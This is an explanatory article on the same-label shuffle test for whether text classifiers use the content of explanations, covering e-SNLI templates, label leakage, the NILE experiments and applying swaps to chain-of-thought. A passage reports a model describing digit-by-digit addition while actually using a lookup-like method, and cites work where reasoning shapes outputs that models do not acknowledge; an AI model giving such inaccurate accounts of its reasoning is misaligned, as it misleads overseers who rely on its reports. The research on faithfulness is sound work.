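# Shuffling explanations between instances to test whether a model uses them

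## What it means for a model to use an explanation

Some text classifiers choose a label after reading both the input and a short written explanation of why a certain label fits it. People build these systems partly in the hope that the explanation will show why the classifier chose its label. The explanation cannot show this if the classifier makes no real use of it, and good accuracy alone does not prove that it does. One way to test whether a classifier uses the explanations is to shuffle them between inputs, so that each input comes with an explanation written for another, and measure how far accuracy falls.

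### Natural language inference and e-SNLI

Researchers first tried the shuffle on natural language inference. In this task, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. Each premise-hypothesis pair is one instance.

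Much of the work on this task uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The hypotheses below come from their instructions, which used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The explanations are illustrative examples.

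| Hypothesis | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | Not all dogs are puppies, and dogs can run without chasing a stick. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | Dogs cannot be running and sitting at the same time. |

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to SNLI, which has only labels. Annotators saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote a sentence or two that had to reuse at least half of those words. The instructions asked for explanations that make sense on their own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was preferable to "It cannot be inferred they are women." In one pair, an adult "holds a stick" in the premise and walks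 away "empty-handed" in the hypothesis. The annotator explained the contradiction by writing "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The researchers graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of just under 10% overall and nearly 20% for entailment, where annotators often gave only part of the reason.

### Content and form

Compare the last explanation in the table with one for a different scene:

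- Dogs cannot be running and sitting at the same time.
- A woman cannot be eating and sleeping at the same time.

Both explain a contradiction, but they differ in *content*, the information an explanation carries about its particular instance. One is about dogs and running, and the other is about a woman and her dinner. They share the same *form*, the wording and structure typical of explanations for one label, whatever the instance. The terms come from *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020), which introduced the shuffle and describes an inference system of the same name.

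In e-SNLI, an explanation's form is a strong clue to the label. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, found that the explanations largely follow templates specific to each label. Without being asked to, annotators often wrote "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs, and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. The dataset's creators had tried to remove one kind of template, in which the annotator pasted the entire premise and hypothesis into a stock phrase. They collected new explanations for the 11% of cases they detected, but shorter templates, filled with a few words from each sentence, remained.

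These templates are tendencies, and many explanations mix them. The stick example uses "implies", a typical entailment word, to explain a contradiction. Still, the patterns are common. The 2019 study took a model trained on e-SNLI and tried to turn each explanation it generated for the SNLI test set into an inconsistent one, either by deleting a negation or by switching templates. The researchers had to discard only 2.6% of the test set because an explanation contained neither a negation nor a known template.

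### Why accuracy is a poor sign that content was read

Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, without the premise or the hypothesis. It was right 96.83% of the time, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) report the same figure in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* and take it as a sign that e-SNLI explanations are largely self-contained.

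A classifier could score 96.83% on e-SNLI by using the content of the explanations, their form, or any mixture of the two. If it used content, it could infer from "dogs cannot run and sit at the same time" that one sentence probably had the dogs running and the other had them sitting, which makes the label contradiction. It could instead use form, by learning that "cannot" followed by "at the same time" goes with contradiction, along with a few dozen similar cues. It would then do well even if it ignored what each explanation was about.

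Giving the classifier the instance as well hardly helps show whether it checks the explanation against the instance. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, repeated the experiment with T5, a more capable pretrained language model. It reached 97.67% accuracy from the human explanation alone and 98.72% with the premise and hypothesis added. A classifier that checked each explanation against its instance could therefore gain only about one percentage point, far too little to show whether it had done so. The small gap is partly peculiar to e-SNLI. On one version of CoS-E, a set of explanations for commonsense multiple-choice questions, the same comparison gave 68.63% and 80.84%. An explanation such as "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is of limited use to a classifier that has not seen the question.

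Some e-SNLI-style explanations determine the label only when read with their instance. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person." It correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". According to them, such cases are a small minority in the dataset.

The general problem, that an explanation can give away the label without the instance, is usually called *label leakage*. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) count an explanation as leaking if a trained model can predict the label from it alone. By that measure, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak. The paper adds that leakage does not make an explanation bad. When asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, one of the paper's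 models generated the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". This leaks the answer, exhaustion, but is also a sensible reason for it.

Other researchers use the term "leakage" more narrowly. *RORA* (2024), which proposes a leakage-resistant way to score explanations, applies it to explanations that restate or paraphrase the label and so offer a shortcut. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) use it for a signal about the label that goes beyond the meaning of the words. They name e-SNLI as a known case, because annotators had different instructions for different labels. For neutral pairs, annotators could highlight words only in the hypothesis, so the position of the highlights alone hints at the label. Carton and colleagues studied only the highlights, but annotators had to build their written explanations out of highlighted words,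 so the rule may well have left traces there too.

The broad definition is more useful here, but it covers leakage through both content and form. Even if we know that an explanation leaks, we don't know which of the two a classifier relied on.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

If a classifier does read the content of an explanation, does the explanation tell us why it chose its label? This is a question about *faithfulness*, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper contrasts faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

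An explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to the model's reasoning, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse the two. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because the judge has every reason to act on it. Asking people to rate an explanation can't show whether it is faithful. People who need the explanation don't already understand the model, so their ratings can measure only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation method will ever be perfectly faithful, and they would rather measure how faithful an explanation is than simply label it faithful or unfaithful.

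By this standard, the human explanations in e-SNLI cannot count as faithful, because no model was involved in writing them. People saw the correct label and explained why it was right. A program that learns to imitate these explanations learns to produce plausible text, and Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of program as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness.

Researchers still blur the distinction, now mostly when they study chain-of-thought, the reasoning text that a language model generates before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025 for *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. In 21.7% of the papers, a central part of the work depended on the chain-of-thought accurately describing how the model that generated it reached its answer.

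### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The model uses the explanation" can mean that the explanation affects the prediction, that its content affects the prediction, or that it accurately describes how the model reached the prediction. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

It is easy to show that an explanation affects a prediction. Kunz and colleagues trained BERT, another pretrained language model, on e-SNLI with and without the human explanations. Accuracy was 99.3% with them and 89.8% without, so the explanations clearly affected the model's predictions. Some systems are designed to have this effect. Camburu and colleagues built one in which a first network writes an explanation and a second network chooses the label from that explanation alone. They concluded that when this system predicts a correct label, one can better trust that it does so "for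 the right reasons". The design doesn't justify that conclusion, since the second network may be responding only to a template.

The *content* of an explanation affects the prediction only if changing the information about the instance, while keeping the form the same, changes the prediction. Barez and colleagues include a related condition, causal relevance, in their account of faithfulness. Under this condition, a statement in the reasoning is irrelevant if you can replace it with its negation and still get the same answer. A classifier that looks only for "cannot" and "at the same time" would fail such a test, however accurate it was.

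A model can use an explanation that does not truthfully describe the reason for its decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives a hypothetical example in which one component selects words from a text and a second component labels the text from those words. The selector internally assigns a negative label because the text contains the word "Iran". It then passes on the word "disappointed", which leads the second component to the same label. The meaning of "disappointed" drives the final output, but it is not the reason behind the decision.

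*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with arithmetic. Each number in the Catalan sequence is computed from all the earlier ones, so a program has to produce 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 on the way to 42. The result depends on those numbers, but they don't show a reader what the program did with them. The program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but a reader who took those numbers at face value would be wrong about every one.

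An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have affected that answer. It might still accurately describe how the model reached it, but often it does not. In one case that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it partly relies on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

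Researchers disagree about whether experiments on inputs and outputs can ever establish that an explanation truthfully describes how a model reached its answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, calls a model's reasoning faithful if it is consistent with the answer and altering it has an effect. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that tests which only compare outputs measure whether a model is consistent with itself. In their view, judging faithfulness requires looking at the model's internal workings, and even that may not be enough. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem".

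### The idea behind the shuffle

The shuffle tests only whether an explanation's content affects the prediction. In a *same-label shuffle*, the experimenter replaces each instance's explanation with one from a randomly chosen donor, another instance with the same label, then measures accuracy again and compares it with accuracy on the original explanations.

Shuffling is informative because it only swaps explanations between instances with the same label. The pair about the dogs and the couch might now come with the explanation that a woman cannot be eating and sleeping at the same time. This still has the form of a contradiction explanation, so a classifier that relies on form should choose the same label as before. But the pair involves no woman and no eating, so a classifier that compares the explanation with the premise and hypothesis should have trouble classifying the pair.

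## The NILE experiment that introduced the test

Kumar and Talukdar, of the Indian Institute of Science, devised the shuffle to check their own natural language inference system, NILE (Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations). They wanted NILE to choose labels accurately and to give explanations that were the actual reasons for its choices. They built several versions, and shuffling the explanations showed that a version favoured by an established measure of faithfulness made little use of what its explanations said.

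### Why NILE writes three explanations

Kumar and Talukdar were dissatisfied with two existing designs. In a post-hoc design, one network predicts the label and another then writes an explanation for it. Nothing connects that explanation to the reasons for the prediction.

The other design is the two-network system by Camburu and colleagues, which predicts the label from a generated explanation alone. Kumar and Talukdar argue that this explanation need not be the reason for the label either. To explain the correct label, the first network must already have inferred it. In effect, the first network chooses the label and passes it to the second through the template of the explanation.

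For each instance, NILE instead writes one explanation for each label: entailment, contradiction and neutral. The presence of a template therefore doesn't reveal the correct label. A classifier scores the three, and the system predicts the label with the highest score and gives that label's explanation as its reason.

### The explanation generators

Kumar and Talukdar generated the explanations with three copies of GPT-2 medium, a language model with about 345 million parameters. They trained each copy on the human explanations for one label. For example, they gave the entailment generator only entailment pairs, each followed by its explanation, and trained it to predict the words of the explanation. They excluded any training instance whose explanation contained the entire premise or hypothesis, which left about 532,000 instances.

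After training, each generator receives the premise and the hypothesis and writes as though its own label were correct. The paper gives an example with the premise "A white dog with long hair jumps to catch a red and green toy" and the hypothesis "An animal is jumping to catch an object":

| Generator | Explanation | Score from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | A dog is an animal. | 0.8 |
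| contradiction | A dog cannot be jumping to catch a toy and object simultaneously. | 0.0 |
| neutral | The object may not be a toy. | 0.2 |

For any instance, two of the generators have to produce an explanation for a wrong label, and the results can be absurd. In one pair, the premise is that a child reaches up to touch the propeller of a plane, and the hypothesis is that a child is playing with a ball. The entailment generator wrote "A propeller is a type of ball." The contradiction generator wrote "A child cannot touch the propeller of a plane while playing with a ball." A classifier that used the content of these explanations would easily choose between the labels.

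### Three ways to score the explanations

The explanation classifier, called the Explanation Processor in the paper, is a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with about 125 million parameters. Below, $p$ is the premise, $h$ is the hypothesis and $t_x$ is the explanation that argues for label $x$. RoBERTa represents any text by $e$, its vector for a marker at the start of the text. A further trained layer turns $e$ into another vector, $F(\text{text}) = \tanh(W e)$, where $W$ is a matrix of trained weights. Kumar and Talukdar tried three ways of computing a score $l_x$ for each label from these $F$ vectors.

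**Independent** scores each explanation separately:

$$l_x = w \cdot F(p, h, t_x)$$

The network $F$ and the weights $w$ are the same for all three labels. Only the text of the explanation indicates which label the network is scoring.

**Aggregate** computes two numbers for each explanation, one meant to collect evidence for it and the other evidence against it:

$$V_1(t_x) = w_1 \cdot F(p, h, t_x), \qquad V_2(t_x) = w_2 \cdot F(p, h, t_x)$$

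It then combines them:

$$l_{\text{entailment}} = \text{LSE}\big(V_1(t_{\text{entailment}}),\, V_2(t_{\text{contradiction}})\big)$$

$$l_{\text{contradiction}} = \text{LSE}\big(V_1(t_{\text{contradiction}}),\, V_2(t_{\text{entailment}})\big)$$

$$l_{\text{neutral}} = V_1(t_{\text{neutral}})$$

LSE is the LogSumExp function, $\text{LSE}(a, b) = \log(e^a + e^b)$. It behaves like a smooth maximum, so strong evidence from either source is enough for a high score. This was meant to help the classifier handle missing or ambiguous explanations. For example, if the entailment generator can only produce "A dog is a cat", that is a sign of contradiction. The neutral score has no second term because evidence against a neutral explanation doesn't favour either of the other labels.

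**Append** joins everything into one text, with a label name in front of each explanation:

$$l_x = w_x \cdot F(p, h, t_{\text{entailment}}, t_{\text{contradiction}}, t_{\text{neutral}})$$

It can compare the explanations in any way it likes. Unlike Independent, it also has separate weights $w_x$ for each label.

Kumar and Talukdar also built NILE-PH, in which the classifier receives the explanations without the premise and hypothesis. They thought this was a more natural fit for their original aim, but it was less accurate. On the SNLI development set, which researchers set aside for checking models, NILE-PH scored 84.7% with Independent, 85.7% with Aggregate and 88.5% with Append. Every version that also received the premise and hypothesis scored above 91%.

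### The form shortcut

Giving the classifier the premise and hypothesis lets it predict the label without any explanation. Append can ignore the explanations and work as an ordinary inference classifier, because it has both sentences in its input and separate weights for each label. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that this design gives them no control over whether the explanations matter.

Independent cannot ignore them. If $F$ took no account of $t_x$, all three scores would equal $w \cdot F(p, h)$, and the classifier would have no basis for choosing a label. Aggregate has a similar constraint. Both designs therefore force the network to take something from the explanations, but it need not be their content. Kumar and Talukdar feared that the network would learn the following procedure instead:

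1. Infer from the form of $t_x$ which label the explanation argues for.
2. Judge from the premise and hypothesis alone whether that label is correct.
3. Give the explanation a high score if it is.

Suppose that $g_x(p, h)$ is the score that an ordinary inference classifier, with no explanations, would give to label $x$. If the form of $t_x$ reliably reveals $x$, the network can set

$$l_x = g_x(p, h)$$

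and the content of the explanation has dropped out altogether. The sentence about the child and the propeller would then serve only as a signal to check for contradiction. Another sentence built around "cannot" and "while" would do just as well.

This shortcut is easy to learn because e-SNLI explanations follow templates typical of each label. Kumar and Talukdar trained an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on the premise and hypothesis alone, and it scored 91.86% on the development set, slightly more than any version of NILE. A network that took the shortcut could match that score, so normal training for accuracy does not discourage it.

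### Training against the shortcut

Kumar and Talukdar's remedy was to add training examples on which the shortcut fails. For an entailment pair, they took two other entailment explanations at random, $t'$ and $t''$, and trained the classifier to score the pair's own explanation above both:

$$\text{score}(p, h, t_{\text{entailment}}) > \text{score}(p, h, t') \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(p, h, t_{\text{entailment}}) > \text{score}(p, h, t'')$$

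They did the same for the other labels. For the pair about the dog and the toy, the classifier might have to score "A dog is an animal" above "Sisters are women". Both sentences have the form of an entailment explanation, so a classifier that used only form would score them equally. To rank them correctly, the classifier has to pick up some connection between the explanation and the pair.

In the paper, "NILE" without a suffix means the system with this extra training, which Kumar and Talukdar applied to the Independent and Aggregate designs. NILE-NS is the system without the extra training, which they built in all three designs.

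The extra training lowered accuracy on the SNLI development set slightly, by 0.3 percentage points for Independent and 0.4 for Aggregate. Kumar and Talukdar also tested the systems, without further training, on MultiNLI, a similar corpus drawn from many genres of speech and writing. The extra training lowered accuracy more there, by 1.9 points for Independent and 2.8 for Aggregate.

Human ratings did not show whether the training had changed how the classifier used explanations. Five annotators judged the explanations for the first 100 instances of the SNLI test set. On average, they accepted 80 to 81 from the NILE-NS versions and 81 to 82 from the NILE versions. They also accepted 81 from a post-hoc baseline, which predicted the label from the premise and hypothesis and then displayed the matching generator's explanation, so the explanations could not have influenced its labels.

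### What erasure seemed to show

Kumar and Talukdar first tried *erasure*, an existing approach that removes part of the input and measures the effect. They took it from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for systems that support their predictions with extracts from the input text. *ERASER* measures whether the system relied on an extract in two ways. *Comprehensiveness* is the change in the model's confidence when the experimenter removes the extract, and *sufficiency* is the change when only the extract remains. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that a faithful extract should therefore have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

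Kumar and Talukdar adapted both measures to written explanations and reported accuracy instead of changes in confidence. In their usage, an explanation has high sufficiency if accuracy stays high when the classifier sees only the explanations. These are their results on the SNLI development set, in percent:

| System | Instance and explanations | Explanations only | Instance only |
|---|---|---|---|
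| NILE-NS, Independent | 91.6 | 69.4 | 33.8 |
| NILE-NS, Aggregate | 91.6 | 74.5 | 33.8 |
| NILE-NS, Append | 91.7 | 72.9 | 91.2 |
| NILE, Independent | 91.3 | 46.1 | 33.8 |
| NILE, Aggregate | 91.2 | 40.7 | 33.8 |

On the usual reading, the Independent and Aggregate versions of NILE-NS look excellent. Their accuracy collapses without the explanations, and they predict the correct label about 70% to 75% of the time from the explanations alone. NILE looks worse because it is much less accurate when given only its explanations.

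However, the drop to 33.8% follows from the formulas and is not evidence of what the networks learned. When the explanations are missing, Independent computes the same score for all three labels, whatever the premise and hypothesis. In Aggregate, entailment and contradiction always tie for the highest score, because both get $\text{LSE}(V_1, V_2)$ while neutral gets $V_1$, which is always lower.

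The exact figure probably results from how the software breaks ties. Potts (2019), in a Stanford course notebook, counts 3,329 entailment pairs among the 9,842 in the SNLI development set, or 33.8%, which is exactly the score a program would get by always answering "entailment". Both designs would always give that answer if the software chose the first label in a tie and entailment came first in its list. Even a network that had learned only the form shortcut would fall to 33.8%.

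Removing the explanations is informative only for the Append design. Its accuracy falls from 91.7% to 91.2%, so it hardly depends on them.

### The shuffle results

Kumar and Talukdar then applied the same-label shuffle to the development set, without retraining the classifiers. Accuracy is again in percent, and the shuffle drop is in percentage points:

| System | Original explanations | Shuffled explanations | Shuffle drop |
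|---|---|---|---|
| NILE-NS, Independent | 91.6 | 88.1 | 3.5 |
| NILE-NS, Aggregate | 91.6 | 89.6 | 2.0 |
| NILE-NS, Append | 91.7 | 88.5 | 3.2 |
| NILE, Independent | 91.3 | 35.3 | 56.0 |
| NILE, Aggregate | 91.2 | 31.6 | 59.6 |

The two systems had almost the same accuracy before the shuffle and differed by more than 50 points after it. NILE-NS usually predicted the right label even when the explanation belonged to another instance, while NILE's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

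NILE does badly after the shuffle even though the premise and hypothesis are still there and would let an ordinary classifier score 91.86%. Independent and Aggregate can use the premise and hypothesis only to score explanations. Through the extra training, NILE learned to give a low score to an explanation that does not fit the pair, even if it supports the correct label. After the shuffle, the correct label has no fitting explanation to raise its score above the others, so the choice becomes close to random.

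With the same formulas, NILE could have kept much of its accuracy after the shuffle if it had learned to score an ill-fitting explanation for the correct label above an explanation for a wrong one. But in training, the pair's own explanation for the correct label was always available and was always the right choice. NILE never had to rank the remaining explanations against each other, so training did not reward an ordering that would help after the shuffle.

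Kumar and Talukdar trained NILE on the same kind of mismatch that the shuffle creates, which limits what its large drop can prove. They acknowledge that NILE responds as they hoped because they designed it to, and that the extra training may have introduced other biases.

### Reading the two tests together

The Independent version of NILE-NS needs some explanation to choose a label, as its accuracy is only 33.8% when explanations are erased. The explanation need not be about the instance, though, because accuracy is still 88.1% when explanations are shuffled between instances. Together, these results imply that the classifier depends on something in the explanations that shuffling preserves, most likely their form.

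The classifier can't be reaching 88.1% with shuffled explanations just by picking the most sensible sentence and disregarding the pair. Plausibility might survive shuffling, since "A dog is an animal" is true wherever it appears and "A propeller is a type of ball" is false. But this version scores only 69.4% when given only the original explanations, so it must also be getting a lot of information from the premise and hypothesis. It can use that information to separate the labels only if it can identify which label each explanation is meant to support, and it can do that from the explanation's form. Kumar and Talukdar had feared this shortcut.

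Append has a similar shuffle drop, 3.2 points, for a different reason. It scores 91.2% with no explanations and 88.5% with shuffled ones, so 2.7 points of the drop come from adding explanations that don't belong to the pair. Append evidently doesn't ignore explanations completely, since the wrong ones can mislead it, but the right ones raise its accuracy by only 0.5 points over having none.

Independent depends on explanations as labels for its three scores, while Append can do without them. The shuffle results alone could suggest that the two use explanations in much the same way.

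### Why explanation-only accuracy favoured the wrong system

NILE-NS does well from explanations alone, which is odd if it makes so little use of their content. Their form cannot account for this, because every instance comes with an explanation in each of the three forms. The classifier must be responding to other differences between the explanations, such as whether a sentence is plausible. The generated explanations do contain such clues, since NILE-PH, which Kumar and Talukdar trained on explanations alone, scored between 84.7% and 88.5%.

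NILE-NS can use these clues when it has nothing else, but it may not rely on them when it can also see the premise and hypothesis. Similarly, a student who can guess many multiple-choice answers from the wording of the options might still work from the question when it is there. Kumar and Talukdar note more generally that measuring sufficiency may bring out correlations that the system does not use in normal operation.

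The measure is also unfair to NILE. Its extra training rewards it for checking whether an explanation fits the premise and hypothesis, and it can't do that when they are missing, so one should expect its low scores of 46.1% and 40.7%. A high explanation-only score would have been more worrying, since it would have meant that the classifier could judge explanations without the premise and hypothesis.

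The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) considers comprehensiveness and sufficiency unsuitable for natural language explanations in general. Kumar and Talukdar argue more narrowly that researchers also need tests designed for the particular task and its data. For example, they designed the shuffle test around the templates in e-SNLI.

### How precise the results are

Kumar and Talukdar report one figure for each version after shuffling, with no interval or standard deviation. Before shuffling, they trained each version five times from different random starting points and chose the run with the best accuracy on the development set. For most versions, the standard deviation of that accuracy across the five runs was between 0.06 and 0.22 points. For the Independent version of NILE-NS, it was 2.76 because one run went badly, and 0.20 without that run.

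These figures describe only accuracy with the original explanations. Two runs with equal accuracy could depend on the explanations' form to different degrees, so shuffling could change their accuracy by different amounts. Randomly shuffling the same explanations again would also give a slightly different result.

This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison between NILE-NS, whose drops are 2 to 3.5 points, and NILE, whose drops are 56 to 60. It matters more within NILE-NS, where Aggregate's smaller drop might reflect either its design or which of the five runs Kumar and Talukdar selected.

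### A follow-up that kept only the erasure test

Later the same year, Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) presented LIREx, a system meant to improve on NILE. It generates explanations from highlighted words in the hypothesis, selects one, and gives it to a RoBERTa classifier together with the premise and hypothesis. They cite Kumar and Talukdar's faithfulness evaluation but repeat only the erasure part.

Zhao and Vydiswaran's classifier scored 92.22% on the SNLI development set with the full input, 90.95% without the explanation and 62.40% with the explanation alone. They conclude that the model depends on both parts of its input and that the explanations "do demonstrate faithfulness". They add that it is unclear why removing the explanation has so much less effect than removing the premise and hypothesis.

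The NILE results suggest that the LIREx classifier, like Append, can predict the label directly because its input includes the entire pair. A classifier that Zhao and Vydiswaran trained without explanations scored 92.15%, only 0.07 points below the full system. Erasing the explanations lowered the score by 1.27 points, but part of that loss may be due to the unfamiliar kind of input. Either way, the loss cannot show whether the classifier used the content of the explanation or its form.

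The LIREx paper also reports a similar experiment, which varies which of an instance's own three explanations the classifier receives rather than swapping explanations between instances. The classifier was trained on explanations from NILE's generators and normally received the one that seemed most likely to be right. When it received one of the three at random, accuracy fell from 91.59% to 85.97%. With LIREx's own explanations, which are less closely tied to particular labels, accuracy fell only from 92.15% to 91.84%.

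Zhao and Vydiswaran attribute the larger drop to spurious explanations, such as an argument for entailment when the sentences contradict each other. But choosing randomly among NILE's three explanations, which are all about the same premise and hypothesis, often changes the label that the explanation supports, and its form changes with the label. A classifier that had learned to rely on the explanation's form and ignore its content would therefore also lose accuracy.

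## Setting up the shuffle: where the explanation enters and which one replaces it

Kumar and Talukdar could shuffle the explanations in NILE because its classifier receives them as text before it chooses a label. In any system, the test requires a point before the label is chosen where an experimenter can replace one explanation with another. The classifier must also receive the instance separately, or the new explanation will have nothing to conflict with. The experimenter then has to choose the replacement, and that choice determines what information the classifier can still get from it.

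### Which systems allow the test

The test works best on a pipeline in which one model writes an explanation and a second model reads both the instance and the explanation, then outputs a label. Kunz and colleagues chose this design partly because it lets them change the explanation before the second model classifies the instance. The second model can work out the label from the instance alone, so the design leaves open whether the explanation matters. The experimenter can also use human explanations instead of the first model's.

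In other pipelines, the classifier reads only the explanation. An experimenter can swap explanations there too, but a same-label shuffle cannot change the accuracy. Suppose that classifier $f$ outputs a label for each explanation $e_i$, and that $y_i$ is the correct label of the instance it came from. The shuffle gives instance $i$ the explanation of donor $\pi(i)$, which has the same correct label, and uses every explanation exactly once. If $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the number of correct predictions after the shuffle is

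$$\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(e_{\pi(i)}) = y_i] = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(e_{\pi(i)}) = y_{\pi(i)}] = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f(e_j) = y_j]$$

The last sum is the number of correct predictions before the shuffle. Each explanation leads to the same prediction as before, and its new instance has the same correct label as its old one, so the shuffle drop is zero whether the classifier uses content or form.

NILE-PH, the version of NILE whose classifier receives three explanations but not the premise or hypothesis, has the opposite problem. If the experimenter replaces all three with explanations drawn from the whole test set, the classifier has no information about the instance from which to predict its label.

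Multiple-choice tasks are a partial exception. Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave their explanation-only classifier for CoS-E the answer options, because it had to choose between them. Its input therefore included part of the instance, so shuffling the explanations could lower accuracy.

The test can't be run on a model that writes its explanation after the label, because the label is already fixed by then. Many systems work this way. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, the most common approach to written explanations is to train a single model to produce both the label and the explanation. They devised two indirect tests for such models, neither of which involves replacing an explanation. One adds noise to the input and checks whether the labels and explanations are similarly robust to it. The other checks whether the same parts of the input influence both.

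An experimenter can also give such a model's explanations to a separate classifier, as Kunz and colleagues did to measure how useful the explanations were. Shuffling them at that point would test the classifier, not the model that wrote them.

### Language models that reason before they answer

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers resembles a pipeline in which the same model writes the explanation and gives the answer. The experimenter has the model reason about every question, saves the reasoning, and then has the model answer each question with the reasoning it wrote for a different question placed before the answer.

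Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, did this with four open models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions. Accuracy was 62.8–75.2% with the original reasoning and 23.7–43.4% after the swap. More than half of each model's answers changed.

However, they swapped the reasoning at random, without matching on the correct option. About three quarters of the donors would have had a different correct option, so the new reasoning usually supported a wrong answer. A model that only copied the conclusion of the new reasoning would score about 25%, and two of the four models scored 25.3% and 23.7%. The experiment shows that the reasoning affects the answer, but not whether the model relied on anything in it besides the conclusion.

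Matching on the answer doesn't fully solve this, because the model can still copy the donor's conclusion, which is now correct. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of reasoning passed from one model to another, found that the text sometimes serves as an explicit source for the answer. An experimenter should therefore remove any stated answer from the donor's reasoning.

*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) describes a similar precaution for diffusion language models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The experimenters replaced the 64 positions reserved for reasoning and left the answer position blank in every condition, so the model had to generate a new answer.

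The model should also answer immediately after the replaced reasoning. If it can keep reasoning, it may detect the mismatch and solve the question again, and the drop will be small even if it read the replacement closely. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) placed hints in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models and let them continue reasoning. That is a sensible way to test whether a hint changes the final response, but it would make a shuffle's result hard to interpret.

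A model asked for an immediate answer may still reason first. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons between answers with and without reasoning. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. They therefore began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. Reasoning improved the most accurate of their 36 models by 2.7 percentage points over direct answers they had only requested, and by 16.0 points over answers forced this way.

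Some experiments move reasoning between prompts without shuffling it between instances. *Thought Branches* (2025) takes parts of a model's reasoning about a question with a misleading hint and transfers them to the same question without the hint. The reasoning is still about the right question, so the experiment shows how the hint influenced the model through its reasoning but doesn't test whether the model checks its reasoning against the question.

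All of this requires access to the model's reasoning, which outsiders often lack. Anthropic's interface returns the reasoning of its Claude models in encrypted blocks. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now also checks that a block comes back with the same instructions and messages that produced it, and this check applies to all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. A request that attaches a block to a different question produces an error. Developers can have the interface drop such blocks instead, but the model then answers without them, so an attempted shuffle would remove the explanation rather than replace it.

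OpenAI's interface also has one field for encrypted reasoning and another for readable reasoning from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, according to a specification quoted in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*. Researchers can still paste reasoning into a closed model's prompt as ordinary text, but that tests how the model treats text from a user, not how it treats its own reasoning.

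### One explanation per label or one per instance

Researchers can run the shuffle on systems that receive an explanation for every label, as NILE does, or on systems that receive only one per instance, but "same label" means something different in each case.

With one explanation per label, the experimenter replaces each explanation with another that argues for the same label. For NILE's example of a dog jumping to catch a toy, where the correct label is entailment, the result might look like this (the replacements are illustrative):

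| Argues for | Original explanation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | A dog is an animal. | Sisters are women. |
| contradiction | A dog cannot be jumping to catch a toy and object simultaneously. | A woman cannot be eating and sleeping at the same time. |
| neutral | The object may not be a toy. | The man may not be a doctor. |

After the shuffle, the form of the explanations still doesn't show which of the three labels is correct, so the classifier has to use the premise and hypothesis to find out.

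When each instance has one explanation, the replacement comes from another instance with the same correct label. The classifier might now receive only "Sisters are women," a sentence whose form alone reveals the correct label.

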